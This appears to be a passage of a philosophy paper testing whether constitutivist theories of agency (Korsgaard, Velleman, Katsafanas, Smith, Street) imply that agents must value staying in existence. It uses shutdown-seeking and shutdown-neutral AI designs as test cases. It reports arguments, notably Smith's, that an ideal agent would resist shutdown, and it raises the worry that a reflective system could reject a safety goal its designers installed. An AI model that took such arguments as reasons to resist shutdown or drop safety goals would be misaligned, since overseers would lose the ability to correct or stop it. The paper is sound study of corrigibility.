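A stronger objection is that acting involves a commitment to the future. Korsgaard says that to will an end is also to will that one will stick to it on other occasions, even when tempted not to. Willing it without that commitment is like promising to be faithful to a lover until someone else catches your eye. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives the example of deciding to write a book, which commits the writer to keep working on days when she would rather do something else.

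In the earned case, this describes the machine well. Having translated 600 of its 1,000 documents, it must hold itself to translating the other 400, and an agent that dropped the task at every distraction would never really have set itself the goal. In the immediate case, the commitment covers only what the machine would do if it were still running, such as pressing the button again if it jammed. It doesn't require the machine to keep running, just as promising to visit a friend whenever you are in Paris doesn't commit you to going there.

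Korsgaard can also handle the passive case, which was a problem for Gewirth's argument. A reflective machine that considers whether to do anything before its operators switch it off, and decides to wait, has still made a choice for a reason. On her account, it must value its capacity to choose for reasons, even if that capacity is useless as a means.

### Valuing oneself and wanting to continue

Korsgaard concludes that an agent must value itself as the source of its reasons. This supports claim 2, that every agent must value its agency while it acts. Claim 3, that every agent must value its continued agency, needs further support, as her later work helps to show.

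Korsgaard distinguishes two ways of valuing humanity. One is to treat it as a valuable property, as people treat their intelligence when they avoid drugs that damage the brain. The other is to treat it as a normative standing, like citizenship. A citizen has the power to vote, and a being with humanity has the power to make its ends count as worth pursuing. She thinks Kant's main argument is about standing, because humanity's being a valuable property would not by itself explain why we take our ends to be good.

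Authority can include the power to end that authority. A parliament uses its authority when it votes to dissolve itself, and its members might still fiercely resist a general who tried to dissolve it by force. They value the parliament's authority but don't want it to last. A shutdown-seeking machine could likewise press the button while insisting that the decision to press it was its own to make.

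On Korsgaard's account of identity, valuing oneself can count in favour of dying. She says an action that would destroy a fundamental part of someone's identity can be as bad for that person as death, or worse. A person who would rather die than betray her friends values herself under the description that matters most to her.

A machine that finds pressing its button worth doing, but sees no point in existing otherwise, can still satisfy premise 3. The premise requires only something by which the agent can tell which desires to act on, and a settled commitment to shutdown can do that. A constitutivist could insist that the machine has no practical identity, and so can't act for reasons, because the definition of practical identity mentions finding one's *life* worth living as well as one's actions worth undertaking. The two usually go together in human beings, but premise 3 doesn't require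 both.

Korsgaard's discussion of animals offers another possible argument for valuing one's continued existence. Following Aristotle, she describes a living thing as organised to maintain itself. She argues that people must value their animal nature because their human identity depends on it. This might give people a reason to care about staying alive, but it doesn't extend easily to a machine whose parts are organised to bring about its shutdown. A norm that came from being an animal would also not bind agents that aren't animals.

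Korsgaard's argument partly supports claim 4, that every agent must value its agency for its own sake and above its other goals. She holds that we must value humanity for its own sake. But respecting a source of authority differs from having its survival as a final goal, so a machine with only one final goal could satisfy this half of the claim. She doesn't assert that agents must value their agency above their other goals, and she says the laws that come from our more fundamental identity need not always override the rest.

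### Kant's arguments against suicide

A Kantian could close the gap by adding the premise that a rational being may not destroy itself for the sake of an end. Kant gives two arguments for something like this in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and another in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

In the first, a series of misfortunes has made a man sick of life. His principle is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more trouble than pleasure. Kant argues that this couldn't be a universal law of nature, because the function of self-love is to promote life, and a nature that used the same feeling to destroy life would contradict itself. Korsgaard observes that Kant here falls back on natural purposes. For a shutdown-seeking machine, an argument from purposes supports shutdown, because its designers gave it a drive whose function is to switch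 it off.

The second uses Kant's Formula of Humanity, which Korsgaard quotes in *Fellow Creatures*. It tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant says that a man who kills himself to escape a painful situation uses a person merely as a means to keeping his condition tolerable until the end of his life. This fits most human cases, because people hardly ever want death for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*, they see it as necessary for some other aim, such as relieving pain or protecting others, and there seem to be no convincing examples of people whose overriding intention was simply to end their lives.

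A machine with shutdown as its only final goal isn't escaping from anything, so it doesn't use itself as a means to a tolerable condition. The agent in Martin and colleagues' model that chooses death because every reward is negative is much closer to Kant's unhappy man, since it prefers nonexistence to what life offers. But that agent never reflects on its rewards, so it has no humanity in Kant's sense to misuse.

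A Kantian could answer that Goldstein and Robinson's machine is worse, because it uses its reason only to get rid of that reason. The *Metaphysics of Morals* supports this answer, since Kant says there that to destroy the subject of morality in one's own person is to remove morality itself from the world, as far as one can. Kant's objection applies whatever the act's purpose. It also assumes that an agent must keep morality in existence as well as obey it while it exists, which Korsgaard's six steps don't establish.

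Even with Kant's premise added, the result falls short of claim 3, because a ban on destroying oneself doesn't settle what one should want. The encyclopedia's rough definition of suicidal behaviour requires that someone act in a way she believes will hasten her death, and that she intend to die by it. The machine that presses its button and the machine that earns its shutdown by translating both meet these conditions, since each translated document brings the second machine's end nearer. The machine that the operators will switch off at midnight does nothing to hasten its shutdown, so it could wish for shutdown without breaking a rule against self-destruction. The shutdown-neutral agent doesn't meet the definition either, because it doesn't aim at its end.

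### What Korsgaard and Velleman say about suicide

Korsgaard doesn't defend Kant's ban on suicide. She asks why a human being shouldn't have the standing to confer value on her own death, as on anything else she desires, if she breaks no other duty in doing so. She thinks Kant treated suicide as throwing away something valuable, which treats humanity as a property rather than a standing. She tries to save the other duties to oneself by suggesting that we should value our standing as a role we have to perform well. Developing one's talents is then like being a well-informed voter, and getting very drunk is like going to the polls drunk. A voter can take her role seriously without wanting to vote forever, so a machine could accept these duties and still seek shutdown.

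David Velleman sides with Kant against a right to die for one's own benefit. *A Right of Self-Termination?* (Velleman 1999) opens with a dinner at which his host, also a philosopher, defended his own right to smoke and die early. Velleman was undergoing chemotherapy at the time and felt insulted. He came to think that his host had treated a person as something one could exchange for enough pleasure.

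Velleman's argument relies on a distinction between what is good *for* a person and the value *in* a person, which Kant called dignity. What is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for her sake, so it matters only if she matters. Her interests therefore can't outweigh her dignity, any more than the value of a means can outweigh the value of the end it serves. He concludes that suicide is wrong when someone chooses it to gain benefits or escape harms, and compares it to selling oneself into slavery.

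Yet Velleman denies that the wrong lies in destroying something valuable. Dignity calls for respect where it exists, but respect doesn't oblige us to create more persons or always keep existing ones alive. It can even call for destroying what we respect, as when people burn a tattered flag instead of letting it decay. He thinks death may be justified when unbearable pain has left a patient unable to choose any end except relief, because the pain has already undermined the patient's rational agency. He says he has no settled view on the law on assisted suicide.

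On this account a rational being can respect itself and accept its end, which is enough to separate dignity from claim 3. Velleman doesn't discuss machines, and his objection applies to some more than others. A machine that wants shutdown as a final goal isn't trading its existence for a benefit, so it doesn't commit the wrong he describes. The shutdown-neutral agent looks more vulnerable, since a Kantian might say that it values its existence less than a paperclip. But it doesn't trade its existence for the paperclip either, and Velleman's view that dignity needn't be promoted seems to permit its lack of preference.

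His remarks about pain also make it harder to condemn the shutdown-seeking machine. If being unable to choose any end but relief undermines a patient's rational agency, being unable to choose any end but shutdown may undermine a machine's. The machine would then lack the dignity that its shutdown is supposed to violate. A coffee machine with one fixed goal would also lack dignity, whether or not it protected itself.

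### Endorsed goals and installed goals

In Korsgaard's argument, whether an installed goal is disqualified depends on what the agent does with that goal after acquiring it. So a shutdown goal would not be disqualified just because designers installed it through training, though a constitutivist may think so.

The first case is a machine that has the shutdown goal only because training produced it, and that never asks whether the goal gives it a reason to act. It resembles Korsgaard's animals, whose desires are their will. Because it has only thin agency, it is not a counterexample to her argument.

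Now suppose the machine can reflect, and it learns that its designers gave it the goal so that it would switch itself off if it became dangerous, not because they thought its shutdown worth wanting for its own sake. Korsgaard gives an example of how such a discovery can weaken a motive. A lawyer finds a valid will that redirects a dead client's money from medical research to a worthless nephew. She could suppress it, but she disapproves of doing so. She also accepts David Hume's view that people disapprove of unjust acts because they usually do harm, and she is sure that this one won't. Once she sees where her disapproval comes from, she no longer thinks it gives her a reason not to suppress the will.

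The machine might treat its goal in the same way. If it came to regard its wish to be shut down as a compulsion that it would cure if it could, it would no longer value being shut down, and its case would be little evidence about whether agents that do are possible. This would also be a practical problem for designers, because a system that was good at reflection might come to reject the goal they had given it as a safety measure.

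But learning where a motive came from doesn't always weaken it. The nurse may have chosen nursing because her mother was a nurse, and Korsgaard doesn't think that identities lose their authority because we acquired them by accident. The lawyer could fall back on her concern for useful results, but a machine with one final goal has no rival aim from which to criticise that goal. It can still ask whether it could adopt the goal as a law, but Korsgaard's basic requirement is only that an agent's principle have the form of a law. The law might cover all rational beings, or only one agent's interests. She even allows for a person who acts on the desire of the moment, provided he is committed to the principle that such desires are reasons. The principle "I will shut myself down when I can do so without wronging anyone" is at least as general as his.

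So the machine could examine its goal and endorse it. If it endorsed shutdown because it might otherwise harm people, it would resemble a man in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* who is bitten by a mad dog and kills himself so that he won't harm others in his madness. Kant asks whether the man did wrong and leaves the question open. But a machine with this motive would want shutdown as a means to human safety, and would stop wanting it if it became sure that it was harmless. To be a pure test of the constitutivist claim, the machine has to endorse shutdown as an end.

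Such a machine satisfies premises 1 and 2, since it acts on a goal it endorses and regards as its own. If the rest of the argument is sound, it must value itself as the source of its reasons, and it can. It stands behind its decision, would object if someone tampered with its reasoning, and treats its choice of shutdown as settling what it has reason to do. None of this conflicts with carrying out that choice. There would be a contradiction only if anything that has humanity must also preserve it, and Korsgaard declines to defend that part of Kant's view.

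### From conferring value to having it

Even this modest conclusion depends on a step that several critics reject. They grant for the sake of argument that our choices make things valuable, but deny it follows that we are valuable ourselves.

Rae Langton gives the most vivid version of the objection that the source of something good can be worthless or bad. As Erkan reports it, she says that we don't expect people who paint things blue to be blue, and that chicken manure can produce good roses. A second objection is that Kant thinks persons have a value that depends on nothing else, but if they have it because they value themselves, it depends on their valuing themselves.

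Langton (2007) discusses Maria von Herbert, a young woman who wrote to Kant in despair after losing a friend's love. She told him that she would have ended her life if she had not read so much of his work, but that the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, did not help her at all. Langton comments that Kant's writings had given her reasons not to kill herself but, it seems, none that made life worth living. Kant replied at length about friendship and deception. In a second letter, von Herbert described a vast emptiness inside and around her. Her case makes the second objection more pressing. If persons have value because they value themselves, it is hard to see what value someone would still have after they stopped doing so.

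Von Herbert found almost nothing worth wanting, whereas a shutdown-seeking machine wants something and pursues it. Korsgaard's argument concerns agents who value something, so a person in complete despair might escape it by valuing nothing, but the machine can't escape it that way.

Andrea Sangiovanni, whose 2017 criticism Erkan also sets out, thinks the argument confuses what valuing consists in with what makes particular things good. Korsgaard may be right that valuing something consists in endorsing it on reflection. Even so, the nurse's work may be good because it relieves pain, and it doesn't follow that endorsing is itself valuable. Sangiovanni groups Gewirth with Korsgaard as philosophers who argue backwards from any act of valuing to the special value of the one who values.

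Paul Guyer objects that if the reason to do something is that one must do it to be an agent, a critic can ask why one should care about being an agent. Korsgaard replies that nobody can act without caring about being an agent, but this doesn't answer someone who wants to stop acting. Guyer thinks she will eventually have to say that agency, rationality, or freedom is simply valuable, which is what he reads Kant as saying about freedom.

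Guyer's alternative would supply the premise that was missing earlier. If freedom has absolute value and morality requires us to preserve its existence as well as its exercise, then a free agent that shuts itself down for good destroys something of absolute value, whatever it thinks of itself. The machine would then have a reason to continue, but the reason would come from the value of freedom, not from what it is to be an agent. A constitutivist who relied on this argument would therefore have given up constitutivism about the claim in question.

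Korsgaard now answers the first kind of objection without claiming that the source of value must itself be valuable. She says that to value a person is just to treat that person's interests or choices as worth promoting or respecting. So someone who treats her own interests as worth pursuing, simply because they are hers, already values herself. This argument identifies valuing oneself with something the agent is doing and infers nothing about where value comes from.

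The reply makes the claim easier to defend and also easier for a shutdown-seeking machine to satisfy. If the machine treats its shutdown as worth pursuing because shutdown matters to it, it values itself in seeking shutdown. The reply also depends on the words "no further reason". Like Regan's Zeke with his worship of Baal, a machine might think that its shutdown was good on its merits, regardless of whether it wanted to be shut down. Korsgaard would say that no end is good on its merits alone, but in saying so she rejects moral realism, the view that some things are good independently of what anyone values. An agent doesn't contradict itself merely by being a realist.

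In a September 2025 article from Cambridge University Press, Erkan tries to rescue the original argument. Erkan borrows Langton's idea that a value could be both conferred and intrinsic if the conferring happens within the person, so that valuing herself would not make a person's worth depend on anything outside her. Erkan then argues that the abilities we use to govern our actions have an authority that doesn't derive from anything else. On this view, an agent that endorses its reasons implicitly recognises this authority in itself and in others with the same abilities.

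The first step removes the apparent paradox, but the second comes close to assuming what Sangiovanni and Guyer wanted Korsgaard to prove. That our decisions settle what we do is a fact about control, and it is a further claim that our capacity to decide has a special status. The fact that people act on reasons would not give someone who doubted this claim an argument for it.

Erkan also considers a woman with persistent depression who values nothing, including herself. On the amended view, nothing is valuable for her, and taking her own life would not violate any value she still held. If everyone were like her, there would be no values at all. Erkan presents this as an acceptable consequence of the theory. But it is a large concession for the claim that every agent must value its agency, because whether an agent acts against its own commitments now depends on what it actually values. Unlike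 this woman, the machine that endorses its shutdown values something, but pressing the button need not violate any of its values either.

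## Velleman, Katsafanas and Smith on what every agent aims at

Gewirth and Korsgaard argue from what an agent does to what it must value in itself. Other constitutivists look for an aim that all actions share, whether or not it gives agents a reason to value their agency. Such an aim isn't obvious. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) observes that choosing to make porridge has little in common with choosing to walk in the park. David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas each propose an aim that both choices share. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), Michael Smith asks instead what the best possible agent would want. None of the three applies his theory to machines that seek shutdown, so the verdicts on the four test cases extend their views.

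### Velleman: making sense to oneself

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why. She stops until she remembers. Velleman thinks people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire holds them back from doing things they can't make sense of. In *How We Get Along* (2009) he describes it as a drive towards self-understanding, and argues that behaviour counts as action only if this drive helps to produce it.

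The drive to understand oneself works together with other motives. A woman who knows she is hungry can make sense of going to the kitchen, but not of climbing onto the roof. Her hunger moves her to look for food, and her wish to understand herself gives her a further motive to do so, because her hunger explains the action. On this view, a consideration is a reason for her if it helps her action make sense to her, and an action is better as an action the more sense it makes.

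Suppose a shutdown-seeking machine has this drive and knows its own goals. In the immediate case, it can very easily understand why it would press the button, because it wants to be off and the button will turn it off. It would find holding back much harder to explain. In the earned case, it can understand translating each document as a step towards earning shutdown. If it gained access to the button and kept translating, it would be like the walker on Fifth Avenue, unless it discovered that it had come to value translating for its own sake. In the passive case, it can wait for midnight and know exactly why it is waiting.

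The neutral case is less straightforward. Thornley's agent may choose at random between a short life and a long one, and if it chooses the short one, it can't explain why. Nobody thinks a shopper fails to understand herself because she can't explain why she picked one of two identical tins of soup. But Thornley's agent also chooses at random when the long life contains five facts and the short one contains none, although it prefers more facts to fewer. It can explain this only by saying that its preferences don't compare lives of different lengths. That explanation is accurate, and Velleman's aim requires only that the agent can make sense of itself.

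On Velleman's view, a drive to understand itself doesn't give a machine a reason to keep running. The walker's problem is that she doesn't understand what she is doing, and a machine that has shut down isn't doing anything. An aim of gathering as much self-knowledge as possible would give the machine a reason to stay on, but it would also give people a reason to spend their lives in introspection, which isn't Velleman's view.

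Velleman's theory therefore gives some support to claim 2, that every agent must value its agency while it acts, since every agent has to care whether its present conduct makes sense. It doesn't support claim 3, that every agent must value its continued agency. His objection to suicide for one's own benefit rests on the dignity of persons, not on the aim of making sense of one's conduct.

The theory also covers fewer agents than it might seem to. A chess program doesn't try to understand itself, so it doesn't act in Velleman's sense, and neither does a machine that wants only shutdown and has no interest in why it does things. Walden lists Velleman's aim among those that critics say belong to an optional kind of agency. Even if Velleman can answer these critics, a machine could have the drive to understand itself and still have shutdown as its highest goal, and the drive would give it no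 reason to abandon that goal.

### Katsafanas: activity and resistance

In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Katsafanas argues that action has two constitutive aims, one of which he calls agential activity. An agent is active in what she does if she approves of it and would still approve if she knew more about the motives behind it. Suppose a man harshly criticises a colleague's report, thinking he is being rigorous. If he would be ashamed of the criticism once he learned that he wrote it out of envy, he isn't fully active in giving it.

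However long it wants to exist, a machine can meet this standard if it learns how its designers gave it the shutdown goal and still approves of pursuing that goal, but not if it would come to regard the goal as a compulsion.

Katsafanas takes the other aim from Nietzsche. Human actions, he argues, come from drives, and a drive seeks its own expression more than any particular object. A competitive person, for example, wants a contest rather than a trophy handed to her, and a contest requires an opponent who makes winning difficult. He concludes that people who act on drives aim at meeting and overcoming resistance. His principle of Success holds that an aim gives whoever has it a standard and a reason, so these people always have some reason to choose the more challenging activity, though other reasons can outweigh it.

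Pressing a button within reach meets almost no resistance, so it is a poor action by this standard. A machine that wanted a challenge could take a harder route to shutdown, just as a climber who refuses the cable car still wants to reach the summit. But while it is running, it could also do something harder than seek shutdown, such as try to prove a theorem. The aim Katsafanas attributes to agents therefore gives the machine a recurring reason to put off shutdown, which is as close as his theory comes to claim 3. A strong enough wish for shutdown could outweigh that reason.

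The earned case suits Katsafanas's theory better, since translating 1,000 documents takes effort. But Goldstein and Robinson want honest work to be the machine's easiest path to shutdown, and a machine that enjoyed overcoming resistance might prefer to break into the safe. In the passive case, the machine either does nothing, leaving no action to assess, or chooses to wait and meets no resistance. The neutral agent has plenty of difficult work making paperclips. It passes up the challenge of preventing its own shutdown, but no agent can take on every challenge.

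All of this assumes that the machine has drives. A competitive person who wins one contest soon wants another, but a wish for permanent shutdown ends once it is satisfied. If Katsafanas's argument covers only agents with drives like ours, the machine isn't a counterexample, but the argument also doesn't establish an aim that every possible agent must have.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith begins with a simple account of action, on which a movement is an action if a final desire and a belief about how to satisfy it produce the movement in the right way. An agent is anything that can realise its final desires in the light of its beliefs. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, counts infants, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents. If a shutdown-seeking machine has beliefs and desires, Smith can hardly deny that it is an agent.

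He can still call it a bad one. Some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. A toaster is for browning bread, so a good toaster browns it without burning it. In the same way, a good agent is good at knowing the world and at realising its desires in it, and an ideal agent is as good at both as possible. Smith argues from this standard to a set of desires:

1. An ideal agent fully exercises two capacities, one for knowing the world and one for realising her final desires.
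2. On David Hume's view, she could have any final desires whatever.
3. Suppose she wants to believe that she sings well. To realise this desire she must believe it whether or not it is true, but to know the world she must be sensitive to whether it is true. The two capacities conflict.
4. A desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge, strong enough to override desires like this one, would remove the conflict. Smith can think of nothing else that would do this as well, so he concludes that every ideal agent has that desire.
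5. An agent who wants to believe next year that she sings well, whatever the truth, is no better than one who wants to believe it now. So an ideal agent also wants to leave her later capacities alone, and to do what she can to make sure she has them.
6. The same reasoning applies to her capacity to realise her desires.
7. It would be arbitrary to care only about her own capacities, so she wants to help, and not to interfere with, anyone whose capacities depend on what she does.

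Smith holds that what is good relative to an agent is what her ideal counterpart would want. If his argument works, every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere, whatever she happens to want.

Smith's examples for step 6 are the part of his argument closest to the shutdown cases. He imagines an agent who is "totally indifferent" to later lacking the capacity to realise her desires, and another who wants to lack it. He calls both less than ideal. The first resembles the shutdown-neutral agent and the second the shutdown-seeking one.

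If the resemblance is close enough, all four machines are defective. In the immediate case, the machine destroys capacities that it should want to keep. In the earned case, it takes excellent care of them in order to lose them. In the passive case, an ideal agent would do what it could to stop the midnight shutdown, unless this interfered with others. In the neutral case, the machine is at fault for refusing to repair its power supply. Smith therefore supports claim 3 more strongly than Velleman or Katsafanas does. Because the desires he describes are final and override others, he also supports claim 4, that every agent must value its agency for its own sake, above its other goals. He claims only that an agent without these desires falls short of a standard that applies to it as an agent, not that every agent has them.

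But ceasing to exist is different from lacking a capacity. Smith (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Agency* that agents must robustly have their capacities "at each moment they exist". A machine that destroys itself has no later moments at which to lack them. A machine that switches itself off permanently and sits on a shelf is a harder case, since it arguably still exists. It would be strange if whether that machine was a defective agent or a good one depended on whether it was then melted down.

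That later paper also changes how the desires combine. Smith now describes three reasons: to help everyone have the capacities of an agent, not to interfere with anyone's use of them, and to satisfy whatever other desires one has. Any of these can outweigh the others in some circumstances, so a machine's desire for shutdown could sometimes prevail. The reason not to interfere could even favour shutdown if the machine was likely to disempower people by staying on, which is the danger Goldstein and Robinson's tripwire is meant to prevent.

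### Bukoski's missile

The conflict in step 3 happens at a single moment, because the singer can't follow the evidence and ignore it at the same time. Wanting shutdown involves no such conflict. To press its button, the machine needs accurate beliefs about where the button is and what it does, and pressing it realises the machine's desire. Its two capacities work together until it shuts down. The machine counts as defective only under step 5, which requires an ideal agent to make sure, as far as it can, that it stays ideal.

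Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, challenges this requirement, which he calls the robustness thesis. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* sets out his objection to answer it. Bukoski points out that things with a function don't generally have to preserve themselves, since a good missile destroys itself in doing what it is for. He argues that unless Smith can explain why agents are different, Smith has merely chosen the picture of agency that makes moral requirements easiest to derive. Deliberation takes time, so an agent's capacities have to last for a while, but it doesn't follow that they have to last indefinitely.

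A shutdown-seeking machine is much like a missile with beliefs, except that the machine aims at its own shutdown, while the missile's destruction is a means to its aim.

Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to keep working until the missile reaches its target. In general, a capacity must last until it has made its contribution. Telling a joke is complete once you reach the punchline, but spending time with friends is never complete, even though you can stop. She thinks realising our deepest desires is like spending time with friends, because we never finish caring for our families or looking after our health. An agent's capacities therefore never finish making their contribution, and a good agent maintains them.

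This is a good answer for people with ordinary desires, but a desire for permanent shutdown can be completed. Lindeman says it makes no sense to ask how close someone was to completing the realisation of her desires, as we might ask how close a missile came to its target. But we can sensibly ask how close a machine is to finishing when it has translated 600 of its 1,000 documents.

A constitutivist could reply that an agent's function belongs to agents as a kind, whatever a particular agent wants. Smith requires an ideal agent to be able to realise desires very different from its own. But a machine that seeks its own shutdown would then have to preserve its abilities for the sake of desires it doesn't have. Regan rejected a similar step in Gewirth's argument when he denied that Zeke must value the freedom to worship a god he despises. Smith is in a better position than Gewirth, since he claims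 only that such abilities make something a better agent, not that the agent already values the purposes they would serve. He still has to explain why the machine should care about being a better agent.

Smith holds that an agent's reasons depend on what its ideal counterpart would want. In Lindeman's account, Bukoski objects that Smith uses "ideal" to mean both excellent by the standards of agency and fully rational, while Smith's earlier work connects reasons only with full rationality. Lindeman replies that a fully rational agent would also need the desires that protect its capacities, because an agent that might sabotage its own judgement would be right only by luck about what is worth wanting. This gives the machine a reason to protect its judgement while it decides whether to shut down, but not after it has pressed the button, when it has no further judgements to protect.

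According to Lindeman, Enoch thinks in *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails* that an answer about what "reason" means won't satisfy anyone who feels the force of the question why we should care about the function of agency. Lindeman doesn't see why Smith's answer is merely about words. But a machine could accept Smith's definition and still wonder why it should have reasons in that sense.

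There is a similar dispute about step 7. Bukoski says it assumes that my relationship to other people doesn't differ in any way that matters from my relationship to my future self. Lindeman tries to avoid this assumption by arguing that any agent might one day depend on any other, so an agent that wants to be sure of keeping its capacities should want everyone else to keep theirs. A machine that is about to shut down permanently won't depend on anyone afterwards, so to include it, she has to count help that it might have needed if it had stayed on.

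Lindeman makes the most important concession in a note, where she says that an agent's capacities could cause their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. If so, the requirement to stay ideal forbids a machine to damage itself and carry on, but not to end its existence. Neither the immediate case nor the earned case would then involve a defect, as long as shutdown ends the agent's existence. To count such a machine as defective, a defender of Smith would have to reject Lindeman's concession and find an argument for step 5 that doesn't rely on desires that can never be finished. Without such an argument, the machine is a counterexample to the claim that every agent has a reason to keep its capacities.

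### Street's coherent eccentrics

Smith quotes Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to "chuse my total ruin" to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, and he wants to show that Hume was wrong about what an ideal agent could want. Sharon Street is much closer to Hume. She thinks an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values. Something is a reason for you if your judgement that it is a reason stands up to scrutiny in light of your other values. Being an agent commits you to only a few formal requirements, such as valuing the means you know to be necessary to your ends. Two agents with different starting values can therefore both be fully coherent and have quite different reasons.

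Street's opponents reply with characters who seem to be making a mistake even though their values fit together. Street discusses several of these "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Derek Parfit's example is a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except for pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Allan Gibbard's examples are a Caligula who aims only to make others suffer, and an anorexic woman who would rather starve to death than have a figure full enough to keep her alive.

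Street accepts that such characters could have no reason to change. She argues that we feel they must be mistaken partly because we imagine them too quickly. Actual people with similar attitudes usually have other values that conflict with those attitudes. The man who is indifferent to Tuesdays would presumably regret his choice when Tuesday came, and we tend to imagine him as someone who should have foreseen this. A character whose values all fit together would be very unlike us, and it is less clear what mistake that character would be making.

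These characters are the closest parallels to shutdown-seeking and shutdown-neutral machines. The neutral agent resembles Parfit's man because its concern for the future has a gap that most people would find baffling. It wants more paperclips both this week and next week, but gives up nothing to make sure it still exists next week. The shutdown-seeking agent resembles Gibbard's anorexic woman because neither puts survival above its aim. But she accepts death in order to achieve something else, while the machine wants shutdown for its own sake.

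The machines have one advantage as examples, which is that there are proposals for making them. Goldstein and Robinson describe how somemight train a machine to want shutdown, and Thornley describes how someone might train one to be neutral about when it is shut down, whereas philosophers have to invent a psychology for the man who doesn't care about Tuesdays. However, Street's eccentrics value things, and she distinguishes valuing from merely desiring, so a machine that is simply disposed to press a button would not be one of them.

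Smith now concedes part of her case. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people who reasoned perfectly would converge on the same basic desires, but he has since concluded that the argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who consider each other's arguments, bring their own beliefs and desires into harmony, and still disagree. He sees no way to tell which of them is reasoning from bad premises without first assuming an answer to the moral question. He also accepts that people can have very different basic desires without any apparent failure of coherence. So his objection to the eccentrics has to rest on the standards of agency, not on ordinary incoherence among their desires, and for shutdown this again means relying on step 5.

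Street's theory can't settle the matter by itself either. It implies that a shutdown-seeking machine with harmonious values is making no mistake, but a constitutivist denies that harmony among one's own values is the only test. To use the machine against a constitutivist, we have to show that it also meets the standards of agency that the constitutivist has independently defended. It can meet Velleman's standard and Katsafanas's standard of activity, but whether it can meet Smith's depends on the disputed step.

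The table's verdicts for Smith assume that step 5 is sound and that shutdown counts as losing one's capacities. Claim 1, that every agent must value its agency as a means to its present goal, appears only for Street, whose view directly includes it as a requirement for valuing an end.

| Theorist | Claimed aim | Claims supported | Immediate case | Earned case | Passive case | Neutral case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
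| Velleman | Making sense to oneself | 2, in part | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible, if the agent understands its lack of preference |
| Katsafanas | Activity, and overcoming resistance | 2, in part; a weak reason for 3 | Poor action, because it is too easy | Compatible | Poor action, or none | Compatible |
| Smith | Helping, and not interfering with, the capacities to know the world and realise desires | 2, 3 and 4 | Defective | Defective | Defective | Defective |
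| Street | None; reasons depend on the agent's own values | 1, when the goal requires action | Coherent | Coherent | Coherent | Coherent |

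## Whether a shutdown-seeking system is a coherent agent

Smith's theory is the only one in the table that counts all four machines as defective, and it needs a disputed step to do so. Many people will have a simpler objection, that it makes no sense to act in order to stop acting. If they are right, the machines are not counterexamples to constitutivism, because a counterexample has to be coherent. The objection could mean that the machine's goal contradicts itself, that no utility function represents its preferences, that it has no way of knowing it has succeeded, or that it would give up its goal if it thought about it.

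### A contradiction in the goal

A machine can be permanently off, as many old computers are, so the goal of being shut down is not contradictory. An agent can even have a contradictory goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". It would soon realise that it had to show classical logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

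A contradiction might instead lie between the goal and the act of pursuing it, as in a case Ferrero describes. A chess player who discovers a conclusive reason never to play chess can stop at once. Now suppose an agent discovers she has no reason whatsoever to be an agent. She should immediately stop responding to reasons, including the one she has just discovered. But any step she takes to stop would be a response to a reason, and so would exercise the agency she is supposed to have given up. Reason seems to demand that something happen to her, and Ferrero thinks it can't directly demand a happening.

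A machine whose goal was never to act would face a paradox, because pressing its off-button would violate that goal. Goldstein and Robinson's machine aims to be off, and that goal doesn't count against the actions needed to achieve it. Even a machine that regarded every moment of its operation as bad could press the button without paradox, since one press is better than carrying on. Ferrero says that rational suicide isn't paradoxical either, because a person who carries out her decision does what her reasons require at every step.

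### Preferences without a utility function

Decision theorists often call an agent coherent if its preferences meet certain conditions, among them transitivity and completeness, which guarantee that it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. A shutdown-seeking agent easily meets these conditions. We can give shutdown a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0, so that the expected utility of an action is the probability that it leads to shutdown. If translating documents gives the agent a 95 per cent chance of shutdown and breaking into a safe gives it 60 per cent, it translates the documents.

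*Agency as Semantic Constraint* (McFadzean 2025), a self-published paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, argues that putting any value on an agent's destruction is a category error, because destruction eliminates the agent doing the valuing. But an agent compares outcomes while it still exists. For example, a woman who leaves her house to her niece rather than her nephew is ranking two outcomes in which she is dead.

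The neutral agent fails the test because its preferences are incomplete. One utility function can represent its preferences among short lives and another its preferences among long ones, but no single function represents both. Such preferences are usually called incoherent because they can lead an agent into the kind of trap that cost the school leaver £100. An agent can avoid that trap by sticking to a plan, as Thornley proposes.

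A constitutivist also has little reason to adopt completeness as a test of agency. Ferrero describes agency, in general terms he thinks all constitutivist theories accept, as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. An agent can do this without ranking every pair of options. Passing the test also proves little, since a utility function can represent almost any goal, however strange.

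### A goal whose success the agent can't observe

A shutdown-seeking machine will never see its goal achieved. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as an advantage. A machine can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but it may be unable to wrongly believe that it has shut down. They appeal to Descartes's argument that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, a thinking agent can be certain that it hasn't shut down. They conclude that a shutdown-seeking agent should worry less about undetected failure than agents with other goals.

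Whether a running machine can be certain that it has not been shut down depends on how its designers define shutdown. If they define it as computing power falling below a threshold, which Goldstein and Robinson also suggest, a machine might still be thinking slowly below the threshold, or might misjudge its computing power because of a faulty meter. The certainty also covers only the present, so a machine that knows it is running can still be wrong about whether the shutdown button is connected.

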